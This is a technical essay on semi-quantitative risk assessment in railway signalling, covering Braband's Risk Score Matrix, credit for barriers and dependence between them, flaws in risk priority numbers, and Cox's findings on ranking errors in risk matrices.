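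The points match Hinzen's figures to within a factor of about 1.6, which is close for such a simple scheme. Braband calls approaches of this kind generally conservative, but the points imply fewer errors than Hinzen's figures in the rows with an adverse environment and optimal stress.

A more serious doubt is that Hinzen's figures, according to the ATO-RISK paper, deal mainly with how people process information and mostly leave out whether they perceive the problem in the first place. The ATO-RISK paper also describes the data as several decades old and drawn from a method used in the nuclear industry. The project therefore also used RARA, a British railway method that covers the whole action from perception to response. For a driver who meets a clearly recognisable obstacle on the open track, RARA gives an error probability of about 0.003 to 0.009, compared with Hinzen's 0.002. The point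 tables give 0.003 for this case (a skill-based action in good conditions under high stress), which is at the low end of RARA's range.

The methods give different results when the driver cannot tell at once whether an object is an obstacle. RARA then gives error probabilities of up to one, and Hinzen's result differs by up to two orders of magnitude, which is four points on the railway scale, or two SILs. For the driver of a fast train, a switch lying the wrong way is probably closer to an unclear object than to an obvious one. An analyst who gives the driver several points for spotting it should be able to show that drivers do notice such switches.

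The ATO-RISK team halved Hinzen's human error figures because a machine that replaces the driver has to match the driver's performance, and overestimating human error would make that easier. When the driver is instead a barrier, the same overestimate is cautious because the barrier earns fewer points.

A driver may also recognise the danger at once, brake without a mistake and still run over the switch because the train needs more distance to stop. No table of human error covers this case, so the points for human action make sense only if a correct action would prevent the accident.

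### Barriers that fail together

If the same driver has to notice both a warning light and the switch itself, one moment of inattention can defeat both barriers. Braband therefore gives the first barrier its full score and reduces the score of each later one. The analyst places each later barrier in one of five classes according to how much it depends on all the previous barriers. Braband lists the points deducted, while the table below shows the points that remain.

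| Dependence of the new barrier | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: no common cause of failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Low: no significant physical influence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium: a single common cause | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High: more than one common cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete: several common causes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

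Two human tasks have low dependence if different people perform them at different locations and in different operational situations. They have medium dependence if, for example, the same person performs them at the same location. Analysts draw their own line between "more than one" and "several" common causes, even though that line determines whether a barrier gets any credit.

The total can depend on the order in which the analyst enters the barriers. For example, a driver's action might be worth 2 points and a technical device 4, with medium dependence between them. If the analyst enters the action first, it keeps its 2 points and the device is cut to 2, for a total of 4. If the analyst enters the device first, it keeps its 4 points and the action is cut to 1, for a total of 5. In class E, a total of 4 gives a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a total of 5 gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

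Both of those rates belong to SIL 2, so only the permitted failure rate changes. With barriers of 1 and 3 points at medium dependence, the order also changes the SIL. Starting with the weaker barrier gives 3 points, a THR of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and SIL 3, while starting with the stronger one gives 4 points, a THR of 10⁻⁷ and SIL 2.

The probability that both barriers fail does not depend on the order in which they are assessed. In the example with 2 and 4 points, the device fails one time in a hundred, so both barriers cannot fail together more often than that. The pair must therefore be worth at least 4 points, even if the driver contributes nothing. A total of 4 thus amounts to complete dependence, although the analyst had classed the dependence as medium. At high dependence, the total can be absurdly low. A barrier of 2 points followed by one of 6 gives a total of 3, although the stronger barrier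 alone is worth 6.

Entering the strongest barrier first avoids this problem. The total of 5 in the example means that when the device fails, the driver also fails about one time in three, instead of the usual one in ten. That seems reasonable for medium dependence.

Braband says that the analyst compares each new barrier with the previous ones, but he prescribes no order for the barriers. VDE's table of contents for the 2011 edition of part 101 lists a separate clause and table on dependence between barriers. A project team should check the German standards for a fixed order and, if there is none, record the order it used.

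Splitting one barrier into several can also raise the total score. A barrier worth 3 points counts for only 1 if it is highly dependent on an earlier barrier. If the analyst describes it as three separate barriers worth 1 point each, all three points count, because a one-point barrier loses its point only when the dependence is complete. The permitted failure rate is then ten times higher for the same equipment and people.

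### The switch: one point and SIL 4

Braband's first worked case is the wrongly reported switch on a fast passenger line, in class E with a THR of 10⁻⁹ per hour per switch. He awards a single point for both the possibility that a person can prevent the accident, for instance at low speed, and the even chance that the switch is not set in the branching direction. This raises the THR to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour per switch, or one wrong report in about 38,000 years instead of 114,000, but the function stays in SIL 4.

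Braband attributes the one point to the human-action tables, but it is hard to see how they produce it. A sum of 1 would mean that no routine or rule exists for the action, and that it is performed either in good conditions or at optimal stress but not both, yet drivers are surely trained to brake in an emergency. The tables also have no row for the position of the switch. The point seems to be a judgement about the whole situation, and it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

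One point means that no more than about one wrong report in three may end in a derailment. The even chance brings the share down to one in two, so the driver has to prevent a third of the remaining derailments. That is plausible at low speed, but the accident is in class E because the trains are fast, and at high speed the driver can do very little. If the driver prevents none, the even chance alone is worth 0.6 points, which a cautious analyst would round down to zero, keeping the limit at 10⁻⁹.

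The even chance is also questionable because it treats a wrong report as harmless whenever the switch lies straight. If the detector reports the diverging position while the switch lies straight, a train meant for the diverging track continues straight on, possibly towards another train. How often the switch lies in each position also depends on local traffic, so a single figure for all switches is at best an average.

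Braband also introduces the switch as a case where the legal limit of 10⁻⁹ applies directly, and he describes that limit as reserved for failures without credible barriers or substantial mitigating factors. If the switch fits that description, it should get no barrier point. For fast passenger lines, 10⁻⁹ seems the better supported figure.

### The level crossing: one point and SIL 3

Braband's second case is a level crossing that fails to protect road traffic. It is in class D (one death), with an initial THR of 10⁻⁸ per hour per crossing and SIL 3. He gives one point because road users may be able to save themselves if the train is slow or they can see it coming, but cautions that "this mitigation is not independent from the severity estimate". He also notes that level crossings are not allowed on high-speed lines and that railways often avoid them on lines with dense traffic, but the final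 score remains one point. This raises the THR to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour per crossing, or one failure in about 3,800 years, and the function stays in SIL 3.

Braband's qualification is important because the estimate of one death presumably reflects collisions in which some road users had already braked or jumped clear. An analyst who uses these reactions to choose class D and then awards a point for them counts them twice. The dependence table does not correct this, because it compares barriers only with each other, not with the severity class.

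The tables are also a poor fit for road users. The railway does not train them, and a motorist who is late for work has the conflict of goals that the preconditions exclude. The ATO-RISK paper in Oetting and Milius explains that German law gives trains priority at level crossings and requires road users to wait at a safe distance. But if a crossing's warning lights fail, motorists may take the dark lights as a sign that no train is coming. The failure can therefore remove the warning they would need to react to.

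The absence of level crossings on high-speed lines is a better argument, though it has the same problem of double counting. Lower train speed gives people more time to react, but it also makes the collision less severe, which the severity class should already reflect. Traffic density avoids this problem because it affects how often a train reaches a failed crossing. But "often avoided" describes the network as a whole, so a crossing on a busy line gets the same point as one on a quiet branch line.

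Low demand may well justify the point on a quiet line, even without any help from road users. The point is hard to justify where both the line and the road are busy, and the analyst should stay at 10⁻⁸ there.

### What the railway has to monitor

A point for a barrier relaxes the requirement on the supplier, but the railway must then maintain the barrier. Braband says that the assumptions behind the analysis may become *safety-related application rules*, conditions that the operator must observe when using the equipment. The operator must also monitor whether the barriers work, typically through its safety management system. According to Deine Bahn (2023), a German railway magazine, Regulation (EU) 2018/762 sets the requirements for these systems for both train operators and infrastructure managers.

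For the switch, the conditions would include driver training and the speed at which drivers can still stop in time. For the level crossing, they would include line speed, clear sight of the track and the number of trains. These conditions can change long after approval. If the railway doubles the number of trains over the crossing or lets trees grow across the view, the detector or the warning lights are as reliable as before, but the point may no longer be justified.

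The railway can rarely check a barrier by counting how often it works. If a network has 10,000 switches and each gives wrong reports at 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the whole network would see one wrong report in about four years. Finding out whether drivers prevent a third of the derailments that would otherwise follow would take many decades. The railway has to watch indirect signs instead, such as training records and actual speeds. When a driver fails to act, the investigation should also look for causes in the organisation. Deine Bahn makes this point about accident analysis in general, saying it should not end with blaming staff.

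These conditions are easier to see with automatic trains. Foreste and colleagues list the outside barriers their analysis relies on and call them preconditions for safe automated operation. They assume that these barriers are fully independent of the new driving functions. Because engineers designed the barriers for trains with drivers, the team also evaluated how well the barriers work without a driver. If a barrier is something the driver does, it loses its points when there is no driver. Either another function then has to take over the task or the original equipment has to meet a stricter limit.

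The horn on such a train is an example of how a technical requirement can replace an operating condition. Foreste and colleagues note that railways typically have to test horns every day to find random failures. Staff can do this by hand, or sensors can check the horn each time it sounds. The analysis also suggests that automatically monitoring the horn's status, with a failure rate below 10⁻⁶, might make the daily test unnecessary. The railway would avoid a daily task, but the supplier would have to build and justify another safety function.

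### When to use a fault tree instead

Braband accepts that the score tables may not cover some kinds of barrier and may be too conservative, especially about human reliability. In those cases he advises the analyst to take the THR from the matrix without counting any barriers, then assess the barriers by another method, such as a fault tree, an event tree (which follows the possible outcomes forward from the hazard) or a Markov model (which follows a system through states such as working, failed and under repair). The severity class and the legal limit stay the same.

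A fault tree is also a good choice when the result depends on the order of the barriers. In the earlier example, the driver fails one time in ten and the device one time in a hundred. Suppose that both rely on the same radio message, and that its loss, with a probability of 0.005, accounts for half of the device's failures. The fault tree treats this loss as an event of its own:

both fail = 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.0050) ≈ 0.0055

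The two smaller figures in the brackets are the chances that the driver and the device fail for other reasons. The result is equivalent to about 4.5 points, between the totals of 4 and 5 from the score tables, and is the same in either order. For a class E hazard, the THR would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The calculation is only as accurate as the figure of 0.005. Such a figure is often unavailable, and a guessed probability would be little better than a rough score. The ATO-RISK team chose the Risk Score Matrix because there was not enough data in Germany to reliably estimate the many parameters of a quantitative analysis.

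Level crossings are a more promising case because a railway can count trains and cars. On a lane with one car every ten minutes, a car would be in the way during a given ten-second danger period about one time in sixty. This low chance earns 3 points if staff close the crossing after a single unprotected train. A road with continuous traffic earns no points. Schöne (2013), in *Ein risikobasiertes Verfahren zur Sicherheitsbeurteilung von Bahnübergängen*, developed a quantitative method for assessing the safety of level crossings after finding that Germany had none. His model uses the characteristics of a single crossing to estimate its total risk and the risk to different groups of road users, so a quiet lane and a busy road can receive different scores.

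## Why class numbers should not be multiplied

Analysts can add barrier points because each point represents the same factor, √10, in a real failure rate. In many other risk matrices, classes are numbered from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, and users multiply the numbers to get a score. This can give an accident with ten deaths the same score as a light injury.

### Logarithms and ranks

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. If a form numbers "minor" harm 2 and "major" harm 4, the analyst knows that major harm is worse, but not whether it is twice or a thousand times as bad. In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, Braband (2016) criticizes a formula in a draft computer security standard. He compares such classes to ordinal data types in programming languages such as Pascal. A program can check which of two values comes first, but the language defines no product for them. He also suggests labelling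 the classes with letters, since B × C has no clear meaning and writing it as 2 × 3 adds no information.

Barrier points do carry more information, because they are logarithms. Addition would work for severity and frequency too if both scales rose in steps of √10:

severity class + frequency class = 2 × log₁₀(harm per year) + a constant

The product of the two class numbers corresponds to nothing of the kind. The following hypothetical accidents use such scales, with harm in FWI.

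| Accident | Severity class | Frequency class | Product | Sum | FWI per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths once in 1,000 years | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.01 |
| A serious injury once in 10 years | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0.01 |
| A light injury once a year | 3 | 7 | 21 | 10 | 0.01 |
| A light injury once in 100 years | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.0001 |

The first and last accidents both have a product of 9, although the first causes a hundred times as much harm per year. The first three cause equal harm, but their products range from 9 to 25. Adding the class numbers ranks all four correctly. For a given sum, the product is largest when the two class numbers are equal and smallest when they are furthest apart. Multiplication therefore systematically underrates rare disasters, which are the main reason for having a safety matrix.

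Adding class numbers is sound only if the classes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The sum of two arbitrary ranks is as meaningless as their product. *Risikoorientierte Beurteilung von potenziellen Sicherheitsmängeln* (Braband, de Stefano and Stutzbach, 2009), a paper on defects in signalling equipment, puts even logarithmic spacing first among four properties that a dependable scoring method needs. The Risk Score Matrix avoids the problem for severity because the analyst does no arithmetic with the letters A to E.

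### The risk priority number

The best-known product of class numbers is the *risk priority number* (RPN). Engineers use it in failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), in which they list the ways each part of a system can fail and then rank the failures:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor in the risk priority number (RPN) usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection number means the failure is hard to detect in time. Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". He objected that it treats ranks as quantities, leaves gaps in the resulting scale, gives equal RPNs to extremely different failures, and is unevenly sensitive to small changes.

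Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) quantified these faults in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*. Only 12% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN. The highest RPN is 1,000 and the next is 900. Some values, such as 60, 72 and 120, each come from 24 different combinations. One more point of severity raises the RPN by 64 if occurrence and detection are both 8, but by only 1 if both are 1.

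Braband compared RPNs with the underlying risks for a typical set of classes with numerical values, like those in standards. Scenarios with the same RPN could differ in risk by a factor of almost one thousand. He reports that the effect is systematic and appears in similar form in every example, so choosing better classes would not remove it.

Some awkward ties would remain even if the class numbers were added, though. Quality Digest (2020) compares a manufacturing fault with severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3 with another at 3, 8 and 10. Inspectors catch nearly all cases of the first, but one that escapes can kill a customer. The second usually reaches the customer and is a minor annoyance. Both faults have an RPN of 240 and a sum of 21. If the scales were logarithmic, the two faults would cause about equal expected harm, and the tie would be correct. Most people would still want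 to deal with the deadly fault first because they are averse to severe outcomes, and neither adding nor multiplying the class numbers accounts for that aversion.

The car industry, where the RPN is especially popular, has moved away from it. AIAG (2008), the manual of the American Automotive Industry Action Group, suggested that the RPN should not be the primary means of assessing risk. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, the handbook it later wrote with the German car industry association VDA replaces the RPN with tables of "action priority". Quality Digest explains that these tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. Such tables are a legitimate use of ordinal classes because somebody has judged the combinations directly, without arithmetic.

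IEC 60812, the international standard for failure analysis, has kept the RPN, but IEC (2018) added alternative ways of calculating it and a method based on a criticality matrix. The contents list of the European edition, CENELEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), shows both the old and the alternative RPN in an informative annex. Ciani and colleagues explain that the alternative is a sum that Braband and Griebel proposed, and that in the standard it is intended for parameters on a logarithmic scale.

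Ciani and colleagues object that the sum makes ties more common, because it can take only 28 values, from 3 to 30, and up to 75 combinations share the same value. They conclude that every alternative has drawbacks and that the classical RPN is still suitable in many real cases. The objection has some merit for a team that must decide which of 75 tied failures to fix first. But on logarithmic scales, failures with equal sums have roughly equal risks, so they should tie, and the product's apparently finer ranking is partly spurious.

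A formula designed to avoid ties can rank a trivial failure above a serious one. One alternative they discuss, with equal weights, raises 3 to the power of each rating (severity, occurrence and detection) and adds the results, which gives 220 different values. A trivial failure that happens constantly and that inspectors almost always catch (severity 1, occurrence 10, detection 1) scores 59,055, while a failure rated 9 on all three scales scores 59,049.

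### A derailment with two scores

Railways use products of class numbers too. The *Risk matrix* from New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, has five classes of likelihood and five of consequence, which are multiplied to give a score. In the agency's example, a rail vehicle derails. Moderate property damage (3) is "possible" (3), which gives 9, and a death (5) is "rare" (1), which gives 5. The agency generally uses the highest-scoring scenario, so the derailment scores 9.

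The death therefore does not affect the score. If stronger carriages made a fatal outcome even less likely, the derailment would still score 9. NZTA lets the user focus on the greatest consequence instead, which would give a score of 5, but offers no rule for choosing between the two methods.

The agency's class definitions can be used to check the ranking. "Possible" means once in two to ten years. Moderate environmental damage costs up to 20,000 dollars, so if the same limit applies to property, the damage costs at most 10,000 dollars a year. "Catastrophic" covers a death or environmental damage above one million dollars. If a death is valued at only one million dollars, one death in 60 years costs about 16,700 dollars a year, which is more than the maximum for the property damage. One death in 10,000 years costs 100 dollars a year. Both rates are "rare", a class with no lower limit, so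 the score of 5 is not enough to determine whether the risk of a death is larger than the risk of property damage.

Adding the class numbers instead of multiplying them would not fix this matrix, because its cost limits do not rise by a constant factor. The upper limits of the first three priced classes are $5,000, $20,000 and $1 million, so the limit rises first by a factor of 4 and then by a factor of 50.

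The scores do little harm in this example, because 5 and 9 both fall in the "moderate" band and go to the same business unit manager. NZTA also presents the matrix as an aid for finding the highest risks in a business and allocating resources, a much less demanding purpose than setting a failure rate for a switch detector. The scores would mislead if someone treated them as measurements, for example by claiming that the property damage is almost twice as serious as the death.

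Railways outside New Zealand also use this method. Gill (2024), in *Non-standard risk model for applications in railway transport*, reports that models based on failure modes and effects analysis are common in railway risk management and gives the procedure of Poland's national network manager as an example. One explanation Gill cites for their popularity is that the guidelines for IRIS, the quality standard for manufacturers of railway vehicles and their equipment, favour this kind of analysis. A company can then justify its method by pointing to a standard, even if the method suits the hazard poorly. The criticism of the RPN concerns only the final ranking, and the list of failures and their effects is still useful.

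### An additive number that sets repair deadlines

German signalling engineers kept the name "risk priority number" (*Risikoprioritätszahl*) but changed how the number is calculated. Braband and colleagues describe a method for defects found in equipment already in service. Switching the equipment off is often no solution, because trains then run under fallback procedures that are less safe than normal operation. The railway therefore needs to know how long it may keep running with the defect.

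The method assigns a frequency number from 0 (once in a million years) to 17 (daily), in steps of about √10. The analyst subtracts points for temporary safety measures and reads the repair deadline from a table. For a SIL 4 function, the table gives:

| Frequency number after deductions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in months | 60 | 36 | 12 | 4 | 1 | further measures needed |

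Suppose a software defect could make a signal show clear for an occupied track once in 10,000 years per signal. The frequency number is 4, and the railway has four months to correct the software. Drivers initially have no chance to recognise the danger and work out a response. If the railway takes a measure that gives them a chance under good conditions, the method subtracts two points and extends the deadline to 36 months. Two points stand for a tenfold reduction in risk, and the permitted time rises ninefold, so the total risk over the repair period stays about the same. Multiplying ranks could not support this calculation. The 60-month deadline is a practical cap.

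The method is now part of the German rules. VDE (2019) placed it in a binding (normative) annex of part 100 of the signalling series. According to VDE, the current edition of part 100, from December 2023, is a full standard.

### What part 101 requires

The 2011 edition of part 101 has 28 requirements, 22 on how to construct a method and six on how to apply it. They do not prescribe a matrix. VDE also included a risk graph for urban railways in that edition and a way to convert risk graphs into matrices and score tables.

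Braband argues in a short passage that the Risk Score Matrix meets the main construction requirements:

| Requirement | Braband's argument |
|---|---|
| State the scope and reference units | The function list and the EU limit define them |
| Be conservative | All tables are conservative |
| Use sufficiently fine classes | Steps of √10 fit the SIL scale and are reasonable |
| Make the tables compatible | Every table uses the same step |
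| Calibrate against an accepted limit | The matrix matches the EU limit |
| Higher risk, stricter requirement | The method has this property |
| Small changes have small effects | The method has this property too |

Compatibility follows from how the matrix is constructed, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about railways. Calibration is equally easy to check for class E, but the limits in the other columns also depend on a judgement about small and large accidents. Van Veen warns that without any outside limit, one organisation may colour a risk red while another colours the same risk yellow.

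When only one input changes, the method guarantees that a higher risk never leads to a laxer requirement, because neither a worse severity class nor the loss of an independent barrier can loosen the limit. When severity and barriers both change, rounding to classes can reverse the order of two hazards near a class boundary. The claim about small changes is the weakest in the list, because the limit jumps tenfold between classes D and E.

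The analyst has some freedom in deciding how large a function is, so scope and reference units are partly a matter of judgement. Braband says only that level 3 of the function hierarchy "seems to be the most appropriate".

How fine the classes need to be is a matter of judgement, but there is a good case for √10, since even a fully quantitative analysis is no more exact. Two hazards with the same requirement can still differ in risk. Harm varies by up to a factor of ten within class D, and rounding a barrier down to a whole point can add another factor of up to √10, so with one barrier the risks can differ by a factor of about 30. That is far less than the factor of almost one thousand for the RPN, and finer classes would reduce it further. Finer classes would not correct the RPN, since the products in the first table above are wrong even though every accident has exactly the value its class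 stands for.

Whether the tables are conservative depends almost entirely on the judgements of the people who wrote them. The two methods from Siemens, for example, treat human action differently. The Risk Score Matrix gives its highest scores to well-trained routine actions. The 2009 method for defects gives no credit for routine, because averting an accident is always an exceptional situation, and treats the person as always under stress. Yet it gives four points to people who follow a trained rule under stress in good conditions, while the Risk Score Matrix gives them three. The 2009 method is stricter in one respect and more generous in another, and both choices may be defensible. But an assessor cannot confirm that a table is conservative from its structure alone, because the points need to be supported by evidence about how often people fail.

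Braband bases the deductions for dependent barriers on experience with human tasks, where one error makes the next more likely, and on analyses of technical failures with a common cause. This evidence can justify making a deduction, but hardly the exact number of points in each cell.

Under the six application requirements, the project team must identify hazards systematically, work out how each could lead to an accident and justify its choice of the relevant scenario. It must also justify the parameters, keep a hazard log and identify the operating conditions on which safety depends. For the New Zealand derailment, a team following these requirements would have to explain in writing why it rated the property damage and not the death.

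### What validation means here

Both doctoral theses that Braband cites as examples of a complete validation come from the Technical University of Braunschweig. One is Bepperling's *Validierung eines semi-quantitativen Ansatzes zur Risikobeurteilung in der Eisenbahntechnik* (2008). The German National Library provides only its table of contents online. Bepperling's method is called BP-Risk, for "Best Practice-Risk". *Deriving a generic system definition for railway risk assessments applied to BP-risk* (Bepperling 2009) based its list of functions on prEN 15380-4, the draft standard that Braband later used. BP-Risk has had at least one use beyond the thesis: *Estimation of safety requirements for wayside derailment detectors* (Bepperling and Schöbel 2010) applied it to trackside devices that detect derailed vehicles.

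The other thesis is by Milius, who built a risk graph for railways. In *Designing a semi-quantitative risk graph*, Milius (2011) considers neither purely qualitative nor purely quantitative assessment satisfactory and gives guidelines for building methods that combine the two, based on the life cycle in EN 50126.

Validating the Risk Score Matrix means checking it against the requirements of part 101. This check can find incompatible scales, a missing calibration or a product of ranks, which are serious faults in many published matrices. It is less effective at finding table entries that are too optimistic. The method also had an advantage in this check because part 101 itself includes it as an example.

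A different kind of test would have several teams independently analyse the same switch or level crossing, then compare their results with each other and with a fault tree. Braband claims that different analysts will reach consistent results, but he infers this from the requirements for a user manual, defined reference units and written justifications. These should help, but only such a trial could measure how far two teams' limits would still differ.

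## Ranking errors that remain in any risk matrix

A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one even if its class limits are exact, its class numbers are not multiplied, and the analyst knows every frequency and severity precisely. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this happens because the cells are rectangles, and hazards of equal risk do not lie along the sides of rectangles. The railway matrix has the same fault, but how much harm it does depends on how wide the classes are and how people use the ratings.

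### Why a red cell cannot touch a green one

Cox defines risk as frequency times severity. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, each hazard is a point in a square, and the matrix divides the square into green, yellow and red cells. A hazard that is twice as severe as another must be half as frequent to carry the same risk, so points of equal risk lie on a curve that falls as severity rises. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow this curve. Equal risks therefore end up in different cells, and every cell contains a range of risks.

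No matrix can give all equal risks the same colour, so Cox settles for three weaker conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through the proofs, gives them in roughly this form:

| Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell |
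| Betweenness | A line that starts in a green cell, rises in both frequency and severity, and ends in a red cell must cross a cell of another colour on the way |
| Consistent colouring | A cell is red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and none is as low as a risk in a green cell. The mirror image holds for green, and all other cells get an intermediate colour |

Weak consistency requires only that every risk rated red be greater than every risk rated green. It allows any number of ranking errors between yellow and the other two categories. Betweenness prevents a small change in the inputs from moving a rating directly from green to red.

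Weak consistency alone implies that a red cell and a green cell cannot share an edge. Suppose they do, and take the midpoint of that edge. The curve of equal risk through this point slopes, so it passes from one cell into the other. Points in the green cell just above the curve have a higher risk than the midpoint, and points in the red cell just below the curve have a lower risk. Some green points are therefore riskier than some red ones, which contradicts weak consistency.

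For example, suppose the shared edge is at severity 0.5, the left cell is green, the right cell is red, and both cover frequencies from 0.5 to 1. A hazard with severity 0.49 and frequency 0.9 is green and has a risk of 0.44, while one with severity 0.51 and frequency 0.6 is red and has a risk of only 0.31.

A matrix therefore needs at least three colours. With only green and red, anyone who moves from a green cell to a red one, crossing one edge at a time, must at some point step directly from green to red.

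A further lemma is that if the bottom left cell is green, no other cell in the bottom row or left column can be red. Each of these cells reaches down to a frequency or severity of zero, so it contains risks close to zero. A red one would therefore contain risks smaller than some green risks.

With all three conditions, Cox proves that the whole left column and bottom row must be green and that the next column and row cannot contain red. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, this leaves a single permitted colouring:

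| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | green | yellow | red |
| Medium frequency | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low frequency | green | green | green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible colouring, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. Many people would hesitate to colour the top left cell green, because it holds hazards that occur all the time.

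If the three-by-three matrix has equal classes, green covers risks from 0 to 0.33, yellow from 0.11 to 0.67, and red from 0.44 to 1. Because yellow overlaps both of the others, a yellow rating means that the risk level is undetermined, not that the risk is medium.

### Ties, wrong orders and worse than chance

A risk matrix ranks two hazards reliably only when one is red and the other is green. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, about 12% of random pairs meet this condition in the three-by-three matrix and 22% in the four-by-four. Both matrices satisfy all of Cox's conditions. For typical matrices, Cox gives less than 10% as an example of the share of pairs that can be ranked correctly and unambiguously.

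Most of the remaining ranking errors are ties or doubtful cases. Cox uses the term *range compression* for very different risks getting the same rating. An article from Wolters Kluwer describes a case in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization's example severity table has no obvious place for an accident with one or two deaths, so it has to go in the same class as the loss of an aircraft with everyone on board.

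A matrix does more harm when it ranks two hazards in the wrong order than when it ties them, because a tie is at least visible. Wrong rankings can happen systematically if severe hazards are rare and frequent ones are mild. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this negative correlation in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare.

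Cox's example is a two-by-two matrix. It rates a hazard "high" if frequency and severity are both high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. Take 0.5 as the border on each axis, and suppose that the frequency and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75:

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | medium | 0.035 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.141 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |

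The hazard with the lowest rating has four times the risk of the others. The lower rating goes to the greater risk all along this line, where every "low" hazard has a risk of at least 0.125 and every "medium" one has less. If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, 44% of random pairs have different ratings, and the matrix ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order. The other 56% are ties, which the user can only settle by tossing a coin. The user therefore gets the right order in 28% of all pairs, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for every pair.

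A negative correlation does not always make a matrix misleading, though. If frequency and severity add up to 1.25 instead, the correlation is just as perfect, but every "high" hazard has a risk of at least 0.375 and every "medium" one has less. The matrix then correctly orders every pair of hazards that it puts in different classes. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to check a matrix, but whether the matrix misleads depends on where the hazards lie relative to the class borders.

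Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats another of Cox's examples, which uses the matrix in the American military standard MIL-STD-882C. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class, but the second has the higher severity, so the matrix rates it "high" and the first "medium". Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The error comes from the frequency scale, whose top class includes both one spill a week and 840.

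### Two tests on real hazards

Cox proved that misleading cases exist, but how often real hazards fall into them is an empirical question. Vatanpour and colleagues investigated it in public health, using infections from tainted blood transfusions in Canada. They did not use drinking-water safety because, although water suppliers use matrices widely, water monitoring data are hard to convert into rates of illness.

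The team placed twelve infections in a matrix with six frequency classes and five severity classes, adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The frequencies came mostly from blood donors between 1987 and 1996. For severity, the team assigned each infection a value from 10 to 100,000. They then compared each rating with the product of frequency and severity. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. Four of the infections illustrate the result:

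| Infection | Severity | Frequency | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | medium |
| TT virus | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | low |
| HIV | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | low |
| Bacterial contamination | 100 | 0.000026 | 0.003 | low |

The matrix made no ranking errors among the twelve infections, but range compression was severe, because the "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It rated ten infections "low" and two "medium", so it could order only 20 of the 66 possible pairs, or 30%.

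Vatanpour and colleagues found a wrong order only after adding constructed hazards to their data. They fitted a curve to the twelve infections and used it to construct four more hazards in a gap where they had no observations. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as "medium", above the riskier TT virus. This adds little to Cox's proof that such points must exist. The twelve real infections are better evidence, and they suggest that ties are the more common problem, though the sample is small. The "actual" risks also depend on the team's own severity values, in which HIV is 10,000 times as bad as TT virus. The team recommends keeping the matrix to inform decisions, but not to make them.

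For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They excluded papers that were published before 2000, did not both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, or repeated an example. All 30 remaining papers broke at least one of Cox's rules.

Thomas and colleagues' main example is a drilling matrix that a trade journal had presented as typical of the industry. It rates three possible consequences of losing drilling fluid from a well. The losses below are midpoints of the classes. The blowout's class has no upper limit, so they assumed a range of 20 to 80 million dollars.

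| Outcome | Probability | Loss, million dollars | Expected loss, million dollars | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | red |
| Loss of well control | 10% | 12.5 | 1.25 | yellow |
| Blowout | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | yellow |

The only outcome that the matrix rates red has the smallest expected loss. Even on that cautious assumption, the blowout has twice the expected loss of either of the others. The Macondo blowout of 2010 cost BP around 50 billion dollars, and the matrix puts that loss in the same class as a loss of just over 20 million dollars.

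The review also found faults unrelated to geometry. One paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, another as more than once in ten years. The evidence that people avoid extreme ratings is mixed. In six papers with enough data, 83% of the probability ratings but only 52% of the consequence ratings were in the middle of the scale. If people chose at random on a five-point scale, 60% of ratings would be in the middle three classes.

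Two of the review's new criticisms apply only to matrices that multiply class numbers. The order of the three drilling outcomes changes if the numbers run from 6 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 6, and moving the class borders can change it again. Reversing the numbers would not affect a matrix that assigns a verdict to each cell directly.

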